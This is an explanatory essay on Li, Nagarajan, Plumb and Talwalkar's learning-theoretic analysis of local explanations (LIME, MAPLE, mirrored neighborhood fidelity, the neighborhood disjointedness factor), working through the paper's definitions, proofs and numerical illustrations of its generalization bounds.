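# "A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability" by Li, Nagarajan, Plumb and Talwalkar

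## The paper and the two questions it asks

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. A common way to explain such a model is to approximate it near one input at a time with a function simple enough to read, such as a straight line. This function is called a local explanation. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) makes two claims about local explanations. First, a model that does well on its training data should also do well on new data if simple functions approximate it closely over wide regions of its inputs. Second, explanations fitted to a limited dataset are more likely to hold on unseen data if each covers a wide region. Each claim is an upper bound on an average error that holds with high probability.

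Jeffrey Li of the University of Washington and Vaishnavh Nagarajan of Carnegie Mellon University contributed equally as first authors, followed by Gregory Plumb of Carnegie Mellon and Ameet Talwalkar of Carnegie Mellon and the company Determined AI. A first version (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) appeared online in November 2020. Li and colleagues presented the final version as a poster at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Nagarajan and Li (2021) explained the results in plainer language in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a post on Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning blog that the website AIhub republished on 18 May 2021.

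### Explaining a model near one point

The best-known local explanation method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of the model f, so f can be a black box.

Suppose f(x) = x², and someone wants to know how f behaves near x = 3. LIME draws new points around 3 and fits a straight line to the values of f at those points, giving more weight to the points closest to 3. If the points all lie close to 3, the line is very near g₃(x′) = 6x′ − 9. The slope of this line is the explanation, and it means that near 3 the output rises by about 6 for each unit of input. This explanation is local, because near 10 the output rises by about 20 per unit and LIME would fit a different line.

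Real inputs have many features, and the explanation gives each one a weight. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. For text, LIME produces the nearby points by deleting words from the document. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, a fault that the high accuracy had hidden. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

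An explanation can expose such a fault only if it imitates the model faithfully. The usual measure of this is neighborhood fidelity (NF):

$$\mathrm{NF}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\big]\Big]$$

Here D is the distribution that the data come from, g_x is the explanation made at the point x, and N_x is the neighborhood of x, a probability distribution over points near it. To compute NF, one draws a source point x from D, makes the explanation g_x, and draws a target point x′ from N_x. NF is the average, over many such draws, of the squared difference between the model and g_x at x′. Despite the name, a lower NF is better, and zero means that the explanations match the model perfectly in their neighborhoods.

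If f(x) = x², each neighborhood is a bell curve of standard deviation σ centered on its source point, and each explanation is the line that fits best there, then NF is exactly 2σ⁴. This is 0.0002 for σ = 0.1 and 2 for σ = 1. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough neighborhood, so a low NF means little unless we know how wide the neighborhoods are.

NF tests explanations at nearby points rather than only at the source point. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) gave the reason in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, where they proposed an early form of the measure. An explanation that repeats the model's output as a constant has no error at its source point, but it doesn't show that the output depends on x. At x = 3 the constant 9 is exactly right, but at x′ = 3.5 it is off by 3.25.

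### Explanations that share one dataset

LIME can generate as many points as the user has time for. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 samples from a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. If a line fits its batch of points well but the rest of the neighborhood badly, a larger batch will help. Each explanation has its own batch, so standard theory covers each one separately.

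Other methods work from real data. Plumb and colleagues built one called MAPLE, which trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on a single dataset labeled with the outputs of f. To explain f at x, MAPLE weights each data point by how often it lands in the same leaf as x across the trees, giving it less weight when the leaf holds many points. MAPLE then fits a linear function to the whole dataset with those weights. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) proposed *RL-LIM*, which learns the weights instead. For each input, a neural network selects training points for fitting a simple model, and the network's reward depends on how closely that model agrees with f on a separate set of "probe" points.

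Yoon and colleagues criticized LIME for needing a distance measure to decide which points are near. Euclidean distance can give poor fidelity, especially when some features are categorical. MAPLE and RL-LIM avoid choosing a distance measure by learning from the data which points belong together.

The drawback is that every explanation draws on the same finite dataset. Li and colleagues call such methods finite sample-based and point out that they can overfit. A linear function of twenty features can pass exactly through almost any twenty-one data points. If only about that many points have substantial weight near x, a perfect fit to them is no evidence that the explanation will match f at a new point. With MAPLE or RL-LIM, the user cannot fix this by drawing more samples without collecting more real data.

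### Generalization, and bounds that say nothing

The same worry about models is much older. A model generalizes in performance if its error on new data is close to its error on its training data. Learning theory usually bounds the gap between these errors using the richness of the class of functions that training chooses from, since a richer class offers more ways to fit the training data by luck.

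One standard measure of richness is Rademacher complexity. For a class H of functions and a sample S of m points x₁, …, x_m, it is

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin (these σᵢ have nothing to do with the width σ above). In words: label the points at random, find the function in H that agrees best with the random labels, and average that agreement over many random labelings. A class with a single function scores 0, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses only by chance. A class of functions with values ±1 that can match any labeling whatever scores 1. For simple classes, such as linear functions with bounded weights, the complexity typically shrinks like 1/√m, so a hundred times more data cuts it by a factor of ten.

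Under a typical bound, test error is at most the training error, plus a multiple of this complexity, plus a small term that allows for an unrepresentative sample. Such bounds tend to be uninformative for large neural networks. These networks can fit even randomly labeled training data perfectly, so their complexity stays near its maximum, and the bound comes out at or above the largest possible error. Such a bound is called vacuous because it would be true of any model. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), standard bounds for deep networks often "predict" error rates above 100%.

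Two years before the ICLR paper, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that generalization bounds for deep networks have a more basic problem than being too large. They trained five-layer networks on increasing numbers of handwritten-digit images. The measured test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while two well-known bounds on it rose at least as fast as m^0.68. (These networks were updated on one example at a time; the bounds behaved better with larger batches.) Nagarajan and Kolter then examined uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds, which limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. They constructed cases, including one with a linear classifier, in which the technique provably gives a nearly vacuous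 bound, even when the class is restricted to the functions that training actually produces, all of which predict well.

Generalization bounds have improved since, though mostly through other methods. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces this progress to 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound for a small network with randomized weights. Many later bounds also apply to a randomized, compressed or quantized version of a network, and may not hold for the original. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) still describe Rademacher bounds as often trivial for modern language models. By compressing the changes fine-tuning made to models with billions of parameters, they guaranteed accuracies within 6–11% of those they measured.

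In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) take the approach closest in spirit to that of Li and colleagues. They take a complicated model, find a simpler surrogate for which good bounds exist, and measure on unlabeled data how often the two disagree. The complicated model's error is then at most the surrogate's bound plus an allowance for the disagreement. Li and colleagues also used a surrogate, but theirs was a collection of local explanations.

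### The two questions

The paper asks whether a model that is easy to explain locally also predicts well on new data. There is some reason to hope so, because the function that training finds may be fairly simple even when the class of all functions the neural network could represent is far too complex to give a useful bound. If linear pieces approximate that function closely, perhaps a bound can use the complexity of the pieces instead of the complexity of the network. For this to work, "easy to explain" has to mean that the approximation holds over wide neighborhoods, since the x² example shows that a close approximation in tiny ones is trivial to achieve.

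The other question is whether explanations learned from finite data hold on unseen data. This matters to anyone who uses MAPLE or RL-LIM, however accurate the underlying model is, because an explanation that fits only the points it was learned from misdescribes the model everywhere else. Li and colleagues say the question had not been studied before. They call the property explanation generalization and measure it with a new variant of NF.

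Others had tried to bring interpretability into learning theory using a single simple model for the whole input space. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) consider a large class of complex models that contains a smaller class of simple ones. The Rashomon set of the large class contains every model whose error is nearly as low as the best. If at least one simple model belongs to that set, the lowest training error among the simple models approximates the true error of the best complex model. The complexity penalty in this guarantee depends only on the size of the simple class. In one of their examples, the complex class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly optimal, and drawing 526 of the 100,000 at random is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check in practice whether the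 Rashomon set contains a simple model, because the set is defined by the true error.

That approach needs one simple function that does well everywhere, and there may not be one. For example, the straight line that best fits x² between −10 and 10 is flat and useless as an explanation, while lines fitted locally do much better. Li and colleagues therefore start from the explanations of a particular model and do not assume that a good global substitute exists.

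Statisticians have used local models for decades. Local regression, which Jianqing Fan and Irène Gijbels analyzed in the 1990s, estimates an unknown curve by fitting a small model around each point, again with more weight on nearby data. But each small model is used only to predict at its own source point, and the theory requires the neighborhoods to shrink towards nothing as the data grow. An explanation has to be right across its neighborhood, because it is meant to tell the user what would happen if the input were a little different. Local regression also differs in that it estimates an unknown relationship in the world, whereas an explainer approximates a trained model whose output anyone with access can look up.

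These differences create a technical problem that neither line of work had solved. If an explainer divided the inputs into K separate regions and used one line in each, its complexity would grow polynomially with K, and standard tools would work. But LIME and MAPLE can produce a different function at every input, which makes K infinite, along with any bound based on counting regions. Explanations at nearby inputs are not independent, though, because their neighborhoods overlap, so Li and colleagues replace the count of regions with a measure of that overlap.

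## How the paper measures explanation error and neighborhood overlap

Both of the paper's bounds rest on two quantities: the average error of the explanations and the overlap between their neighborhoods. NF would be the natural choice for the error, but the proofs don't work with it. Li and colleagues therefore defined a variant called mirrored neighborhood fidelity (MNF):

$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big]\Big]$$

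To compute MNF, one draws a target point x from the data distribution D, then a source point x′ from the neighborhood of x, and makes the explanation g_{x′}. MNF is the average squared difference between the model and that explanation at x. For NF, the source point comes from D and the target point from the source's neighborhood. A lower MNF is again better.

For f(x) = x² and the best-fitting lines, swapping the source and target points doesn't change the error. Each line is parallel to the tangent at its source point and σ² above it, so at a distance u from that point it differs from the model's output by u² − σ². With σ = 0.1, the line made at 3 is off by 0.24 at 3.5, and the line made at 3.5 is off by the same amount at 3. Because the error depends only on the distance between the two points, MNF and NF both equal the average of (u² − σ²)², which is 2σ⁴. For most models the error also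 depends on where the target point lies, so the two measures differ.

### Why the target points have to be real data

The target points in MNF are drawn from D, so they are the kind of input the model was built for. Those in NF are real inputs plus random displacements, so they follow a blurred version of D and can include inputs that never occur. For example, age and years of employment are correlated in real people, but shifting each at random can produce a ten-year-old with twenty years of work experience.

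The proofs need target points drawn from D because a model's test error is an average over D. At each target point, the proofs compare the model with the explanation, and the explanation with the correct answer. If Li and colleagues had used NF, they would have needed extra terms to account for the mismatch between D and its blurred version.

MNF does not get rid of the blur, which moves to the source points. Seen from a single source point x′, the target points follow a distribution whose density at x is proportional to

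$$p_D(x)\,\cdot\,p_{N_x}(x')$$

An input therefore counts for more if it is common in the data and if it is close to x′. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, multiplied the same two factors to build neighborhoods for Shapley values. (Shapley values divide a prediction among the features according to how much the output changes, on average, as each feature becomes known.)

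Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because D is unknown. But one can minimize MNF on a sample of m data points by solving a separate regression for each source point:

$$g_{x'} = \arg\min_{h}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x_i)-h(x_i)\big)^2\,p_{N_{x_i}}(x')$$

where h ranges over the simple functions allowed as explanations. The user runs f on every data point, gives each point x_i a weight equal to the density of its neighborhood at x′, and fits a line by weighted least squares. If the neighborhoods are bell curves with σ = 1, a data point one unit from x′ has 61% of the weight of a point at x′ itself, and a point three units away has about 1%. This minimizes the MNF of the whole sample because that quantity is an integral over source points, and each source point has its own function to adjust.

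### A model that misbehaves only where there are no data

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of MNF with a model of two features:

$$f(x) = x_1 - \beta x_1x_2^2$$

In the data, x₁ follows a standard normal distribution and x₂ is always 0. The second term is therefore 0 on every such input, and the model outputs x₁. For someone who cares about these inputs, a good explanation would give x₁ a weight of 1.

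Fitting by NF with a standard two-dimensional bell curve around the origin instead gives x₁ the weight 1 − β, because almost every target point has a nonzero x₂ and the average of x₂² is 1. For β = 10 the weight is −9, so the explanation shows the output falling steeply as x₁ rises, although on real data it always rises. More samples don't help, because −9 is the best linear fit to the neighborhood even with infinitely many. Within that neighborhood, the weight −9 has an average squared error of 200, compared with 300 for the correct weight of 1. On the real data, the error is 100 for the weight −9 and 0 for the weight 1.

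MNF fits only to points with x₂ = 0, and two distinct data points are enough to recover the weight 1. (The weight on x₂ stays undetermined because x₂ never varies in the data.) Narrower neighborhoods would also bring the weight under NF closer to 1. With width σ, that weight is 1 − βσ², which is 0.9 for β = 10 and σ = 0.1. But β can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed width keeps the weight close to 1 for every model.

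The example is artificial, but people can build such models on purpose. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on explanations that query the model at unrealistic inputs. The attacked models relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real inputs. Slack and colleagues changed how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs, and the sensitive feature's Shapley values were then zero.

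### What MNF gives up

Li and colleagues list several drawbacks of MNF, which they think may be acceptable depending on the use. The most serious one affects rare inputs. Suppose the data follow a standard bell curve, the neighborhoods have σ = 1, and f(x) = x². Only about one data point in 740 lies above 3. For the source point x′ = 3, the target points average 1.5, because inputs near 1 are much more common than inputs near 3. The line that minimizes MNF at 3 therefore has a slope of 3, although the model's slope at that point is 6. Li and colleagues give disease diagnosis as a case where this could matter, since a doctor with an unusual patient might get an explanation of how the model treats more typical ones.

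They suggest using narrower neighborhoods around rare points as one remedy. In the x² example, σ = 0.1 raises the slope at x = 3 to 5.94, but few data points then carry any weight. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that small neighborhoods make explanations more variable where data are sparse, and suggest choosing the width so that the nearest quarter of the data carries at most 75% of the weight. That rule tends to widen neighborhoods, so without more data it seems hard to get an explanation at a rare point that is both stable and truly local.

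*Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) partly solves this problem. It fits a weighted linear model to real outcomes around each input, guided by a black-box model. It adds one artificial data point at the input, labeled with the black box's prediction, and gives that point more weight when few real points are similar. On a fuel-economy dataset with 235 training cars, the effective number of cars behind each fit ranged from 39 to 172. The artificial point pulls the fit towards the black box's output at that input, but the slopes, which are the explanation, still depend mostly on the neighbors.

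MNF explanations are also harder to describe to a user. With NF, the user can choose the window, for example everything within one unit of the input. An MNF explanation is valid for realistic inputs near the source point, and the shape of that region depends on the unknown distribution D. Li and colleagues would tell users to apply the explanation only to realistic inputs, which assumes that users can recognize them. This is a more severe case of a general problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of crediting features depends on assumptions, including which neighborhood counts as local, and that anyone who reports an explanation should report those assumptions with it.

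It is also odd that MNF averages over explanations made at blurred source points, some of which are unrealistic. One could instead use NF with the target distribution given above. The explanations would be the same, and every source point would be real. But this version is hard to compute because it requires sampling from a distribution that involves D, while the original MNF needs only the data and a neighborhood around each point.

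The last drawback appears when one feature duplicates another. If the toy example had a third feature, with x₃ = x₁ on all real inputs, the explanations x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ would all agree with the model on every data point and have an MNF of zero. Only x₁ affects the model's output, but MNF doesn't rank that explanation above the other two. Minimizing NF would correctly give x₃ no weight, because NF's target points break the link between the two features, but it would still give x₁ the weight 1 − β.

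Which failure is worse depends on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reached this conclusion for two versions of Shapley values, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that respects them. When they explained a model of loan defaults, the version that breaks correlations was much better at identifying changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk. Changing a feature that the model ignores would not lower that risk. In a simulated drug study where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the version that respects correlations recovered more of the true genes. There, the researcher uses the model only to learn about biology. MNF suits a user who wants to predict the model's output on realistic inputs, but not one who wants to know what would happen if one feature changed alone.

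Taufiq and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by changing features independently and discarding the results that fall outside a region around the real data. This protects against the attack by Slack and colleagues and is less sensitive to correlations than earlier methods restricted to real data. It would probably still fail when one feature exactly duplicates another. If the region is a thin band around x₃ = x₁, fixing x₃ forces x₁ to nearly the same value, and x₃ gets about half the credit.

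Li and colleagues make more modest claims for MNF in the published paper than in the first version. In the first version, from November 2020, they wrote that MNF "naturally complements NF and offers a unique advantage" for judging explanations on realistic data. In the ICLR version, they wrote that it "may naturally complement NF", called the advantage potential, and presented the case for MNF as "an exploratory argument". They also added a paragraph explaining why the proofs require MNF. The toy example and the list of drawbacks are nearly the same in both versions.

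### Measuring the overlap

The other quantity in the bounds is the neighborhood disjointedness factor, ρ_S. For a sample S of m data points, it is

$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_{N_{x_i}}(x')\big)^2}\;dx'$$

The quantity ρ_S is the root mean square of the m neighborhood densities at a source point x′, integrated over all possible x′.

If all the neighborhoods are identical, the root mean square of the m densities is their common value, which integrates to 1, so ρ_S = 1. If no two neighborhoods overlap, at most one density is nonzero at any x′, and the root mean square is that density divided by √m. Each neighborhood then adds 1/√m to the integral, so ρ_S = √m. Every other arrangement falls between these extremes. For example, take two neighborhoods, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 1.5. The overlap contributes 0.5 and the remaining parts about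 0.71, so ρ_S is about 1.21, compared with about 1.41 for two separate neighborhoods.

Li and colleagues also work out an intermediate case. Suppose there are M possible inputs, all equally likely, and each neighborhood spreads evenly over a fraction q of them. Each neighborhood then gives probability 1/(Mq) to each of its inputs. If every input lies in equally many neighborhoods, that number is mq, and

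$$\rho_S = M\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\cdot mq\cdot\frac{1}{(Mq)^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}$$

Li and colleagues write the fraction as q = 1/m^(1−k), with k between 0 and 1, which gives ρ_S = m^((1−k)/2). With m = 10,000 data points, the values are:

| Share of the data in each neighborhood | Data points in each neighborhood | k | ρ_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

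With a million data points, neighborhoods that each hold 1% of the data would still give ρ_S = 10, but the largest possible value would be 1,000 instead of 100. Collecting more data therefore widens the gap between ρ_S and its maximum if each neighborhood keeps the same share of the data.

Li and colleagues interpret ρ_S as a bound on the "effective number" of pieces in the explanations. Suppose an explainer fits one simple function in each of K separate regions, and the m data points divide evenly among the regions. Each function has m/K points to learn from, so its Rademacher complexity is about √(K/m), and so is that of the whole explainer. For overlapping neighborhoods, the corresponding quantity is ρ_S times the complexity of one simple function on the full sample, or about ρ_S/√m. (The bounds also include a logarithmic factor.) The two expressions match when K = ρ_S², so strictly the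 square of ρ_S acts as the number of pieces. Neighborhoods that each hold 1% of the data have ρ_S = 10 and behave like 100 separate regions, the same number needed to cover the data without overlap. An explainer can therefore produce a different line at every input and still be no more complex than one with 100 lines.

Computing the integral on a grid is infeasible with many features, so Li and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They pick a data point at random and draw x′ from its neighborhood. They then divide the square root of the sum of the squared neighborhood densities at x′ by the sum of those densities, and multiply by √m. If n neighborhoods cover x′ with equal density, the result is √(m/n). The average over many draws is an unbiased estimate of ρ_S, and with 10m draws the chance of an error above 0.5 is about 1%.

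Neighborhoods overlap much less as the number of features grows. If the data follow a standard bell curve in d independent features and the neighborhoods are bell curves of width σ, ρ_S approaches (1 + 2/σ²)^(d/4) as the sample grows. For σ = 1 this is 1.3 with one feature, 16 with ten and 243 with twenty. Since ρ_S cannot exceed √m, it could reach 243 only in a sample of at least 59,049 points. Wider neighborhoods would lower ρ_S, but they usually raise MNF, because each line then has to fit the model over a larger region. Craig and colleagues avoid this problem by treating two inputs as close when the black box gives them similar predictions, so they compare a single number however many features there are.

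## The two bounds, their proofs and their limits

Both bounds rest on one lemma, which limits the complexity of an explainer that may use a different simple function at every input. Write G_local for the class of simple functions, such as linear functions with bounded weights. Write G for the class of explainers g, each of which assigns a member g_{x′} of G_local to every source point x′. For a loss L that changes by at most c when the prediction changes by 1, Li and colleagues proved that

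$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{g\in G}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_{x_i}}\big[L(g_{x'}(x_i),y_i)\big]\Big]\;\le\; c\,\rho_S\,(\ln m+1)\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}^*_S(G_{\text{local}})$$

The left side is the Rademacher complexity of the explainers, with random signs σᵢ as before. The prediction at xᵢ depends on which nearby source point supplies the explanation, so the formula averages the loss over source points from the neighborhood of xᵢ. The right side is the complexity of the simple functions alone, multiplied by the disjointedness factor and a logarithm.

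The star marks a slightly enlarged version of the local complexity, the largest value of $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_T(G_{\text{local}})\sqrt{|T|/m}$ over all subsets T of the sample. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most α, this value is at most α times the length of the longest input, divided by √m, so it shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary version.

### How the proof of the lemma works

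The difficulty is that the supremum has m different averages inside it, one for each neighborhood. Li and colleagues first rewrite them all as averages over one shared distribution D̃, which can be any distribution that covers every neighborhood. To compensate, each data point x_i gets a weight that depends on the source point:

$$w_i=\frac{p_{N_{x_i}}(x')}{p_{\tilde D}(x')}$$

The average over x′ is now the same for every data point, so it can move outside the supremum. This cannot lower the value, because picking the best function separately at each x′ does at least as well as picking one explainer for all of them. At a fixed x′, only the single function g_{x′} matters, not the infinitely many functions that make up an explainer, so the supremum over G becomes a supremum over G_local.

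Each x′ now has one simple function and a sample with unequal weights, but Rademacher complexity is defined for equally weighted points. The proof therefore splits the sample into layers, with equal weights within each layer. Suppose three points have weights 1, 2 and 4. The bottom layer contains all three points with weight 1, the next contains the two heavier points with weight 1, and the top layer contains only the heaviest point, with weight 2. Each point's weights across the layers add up to its original weight.

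With the weights sorted from smallest to largest and w₀ = 0, layer j contains m + 1 − j points of weight w_j − w_{j−1}. A standard result, the contraction lemma, replaces the loss by the function itself at the cost of the factor c. The layers together then contribute at most

$$\frac{c\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}^*_S(G_{\text{local}})}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(w_j-w_{j-1})\sqrt{m+1-j}$$

Rearranging the sum shows that it is at most the sum of w_j/√(m + 1 − j). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most

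$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m}$$

The series under the second root is at most ln m + 1, so the root is at most √(ln m + 1). Li and colleagues bound the root by ln m + 1 instead, which is valid but looser than necessary.

The remaining step is to average over x′. The quantity √(Σw_j²)/√m is the root mean square of the neighborhood densities at x′ divided by the density of D̃ at x′. Averaging this ratio over D̃ cancels the density of D̃ and leaves the integral that defines ρ_S. Li and colleagues choose D̃ so that the ratio equals ρ_S at every x′, but any other D̃ that covers the neighborhoods would give the same average.

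### Theorem 1: from explanations to the model's test error

Suppose the labels, the model's outputs and the explanations' outputs all lie between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample S, the following holds for every model f and every explainer g:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]\le\;&\frac4m\sum_{i=1}^m(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+2\,\mathrm{MNF}(f,g)+\frac4m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_{x_i}}\big[(f(x_i)-g_{x'}(x_i))^2\big]\\&+16B\,\rho_S\,(\ln m+1)\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}^*_S(G_{\text{local}})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\end{aligned}$$

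In words, the test error of f is at most four times its training error, plus twice the test MNF, plus four times the train MNF, plus a complexity term and a small allowance for an unlucky sample. (Strictly, the allowance should also grow with the range of the squared error.)

The derivation compares both the model's prediction and the correct answer with the explanations' predictions. For any numbers a, b and c, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − c)² + 2(c − b)². Setting a = f(x), b = y and c = g_{x′}(x) and averaging shows that the error of f is at most twice the test MNF, which is the distance between f and the explanations, plus twice the explanations' error in predicting y.

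The lemma helps bound the explanations' own error. Squared error on this range changes by at most 4B per unit of prediction, so c = 4B. By a standard Rademacher bound, the explanations' test error is then at most their training error plus twice the complexity in the lemma (8Bρ_S(ln m + 1) times the local complexity) plus the allowance. Applying the same inequality to the training data shows that the explanations' training error is at most twice the train MNF plus twice the training error of f. Doubling every term in the resulting bound gives the constants in the theorem.

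As intended, the bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the class that f comes from, because the argument about random labels concerns only the explainer. But because of the factor of 4, even with perfect explanations and unlimited data, the theorem guarantees only that the test error is at most four times the training error, so it suits models that fit their training data almost exactly.

The neighborhoods are used only in the proof. Neither f nor its test error depends on them, so one can choose the width that gives the lowest bound. (Trying twenty widths means replacing δ by δ/20, which loosens the bound only slightly.) How well this works depends on the number of features. For f(x) = x² with normally distributed data, narrowing the neighborhoods from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1 cuts the MNF from 2 to 0.0002, while ρ_S in a large sample rises only from 1.3 to 3.8. If the inputs also have nine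 irrelevant features, the same linear explanations have the same MNF, but the large-sample limit of ρ_S rises from 16 to about 573,000. At σ = 0.1, ρ_S is therefore close to its maximum of √m in any realistic sample.

### Theorem 2: from the fitted data to new data

For the other bound, f is a fixed function and its outputs take the place of the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every explainer g satisfies

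$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_{x_i}}\big[(f(x_i)-g_{x'}(x_i))^2\big]+8B\,\rho_S\,(\ln m+1)\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}^*_S(G_{\text{local}})+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Test MNF is therefore at most train MNF plus the complexity term and the allowance. The proof uses the middle step of the previous proof, with f(x) in place of y. It doesn't need to split anything in two, so train MNF has a coefficient of 1 and the complexity term is half as large as in the previous bound.

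Width matters differently here because it changes the explanations themselves. In narrow neighborhoods, each function has few data points to learn from and can overfit, while wide neighborhoods raise train MNF. Li and colleagues conclude that users who want explanations that hold on unseen points should not make neighborhoods too narrow.

In an earlier guarantee, neighborhood width has the opposite effect. In the workshop paper *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) considered the best possible line in each neighborhood, as if the user could query f there without limit. They bounded the gap between the average error at n source points and the average over all source points by C(σ)√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where C(σ) is an upper limit on the variance of f within a neighborhood. Narrower neighborhoods lower that variance and so tighten the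 bound. The two results are consistent because a line fitted with unlimited data cannot overfit, whereas in Theorem 2 all the explanations share m points.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2 answers the question about MAPLE only indirectly, because MAPLE doesn't minimize train MNF. They argue that MAPLE still keeps train MNF low, since it fits each function to the points near its source point, and nearby pairs get the most weight in train MNF. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. An explainer that minimized train MNF, like the weighted regression they propose, would get a direct guarantee.

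MAPLE's neighborhoods are a further obstacle because the theorem assumes neighborhoods fixed without reference to S, while MAPLE takes its weights from a random forest trained on the same data points as the linear fits. Li and colleagues reply that theorists often analyze random forests under a similar assumption, that one half of the data determines the splits and the other half determines the predictions. A MAPLE user could divide the data in the same way, but each fit would then have fewer points. One could also evaluate MAPLE's explanations with bell-curve neighborhoods chosen beforehand. Theorem 2 would then apply, since it covers every explainer in the class, but its guarantee would be for those neighborhoods, not MAPLE's own.

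A simpler option for a user with data to spare is to measure the MNF on points that neither f nor the explainer has used. With B = 1 and 10,000 such points, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one) implies that, with 95% probability, the true MNF is at most 0.05 above the measured value. This works even if the neighborhoods were learned from the fitting data. Theorem 2 is more useful for understanding why explanations overfit than for certifying a particular set of them.

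### The size of the bound in one case

Li and colleagues report no numerical value for either bound, so here is an illustration with assumed numbers. Let B = 1, m = 10,000 and the local complexity be 1/√m = 0.01. Let ρ_S be m^0.2, or about 6.3, which is roughly the growth rate that Li and colleagues found for well-chosen widths. The complexity term in Theorem 1 is then

$$\frac{16\cdot 6.3\cdot 10.2}{100}\approx 10.3$$

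The squared error cannot exceed 4 when every value lies between −1 and 1, so the bound is vacuous. Using √(ln m + 1), which is all the proof needs, brings the term down to about 3.2:

| Neighborhoods | ρ_S | Complexity term as stated | With √(ln m + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| ρ_S = m^0.2 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| Disjoint | 100 | 163 | 51 |

The correction matters more for the sample size. If ρ_S keeps growing as m^0.2, it takes about 770,000 data points for the term as stated to fall below 4, compared with about 4,200 with the square root.

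For linear explanations, the proof needs neither the layers nor the logarithm. The sum of σᵢwᵢh(xᵢ) is then the dot product of h's weight vector with the sum of σᵢwᵢxᵢ, and the average length of that second sum is at most √(Σwᵢ²) times the length of the longest input. This brings the term to about 1.0, which is still a weak guarantee, because a model that outputs 0 for every input also has a squared error of at most 1. The corresponding values in Theorem 2 are half as large, at 5.2, 1.6 and 0.5.

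These bounds are therefore valuable for the quantities they connect, not for the numbers they produce. Li and colleagues defend Theorem 1 similarly, considering it theoretically valuable because it links interpretability to generalization.

### Whether hard-to-explain models predict badly

Li and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from Theorem 1. If simple functions fit f only in tiny neighborhoods, the complexity term is large, "implying that a hard-to-interpret f results in bad generalization". In their blog post, they likewise describe a bound with ρ_S = √m as "suggesting no generalization!"

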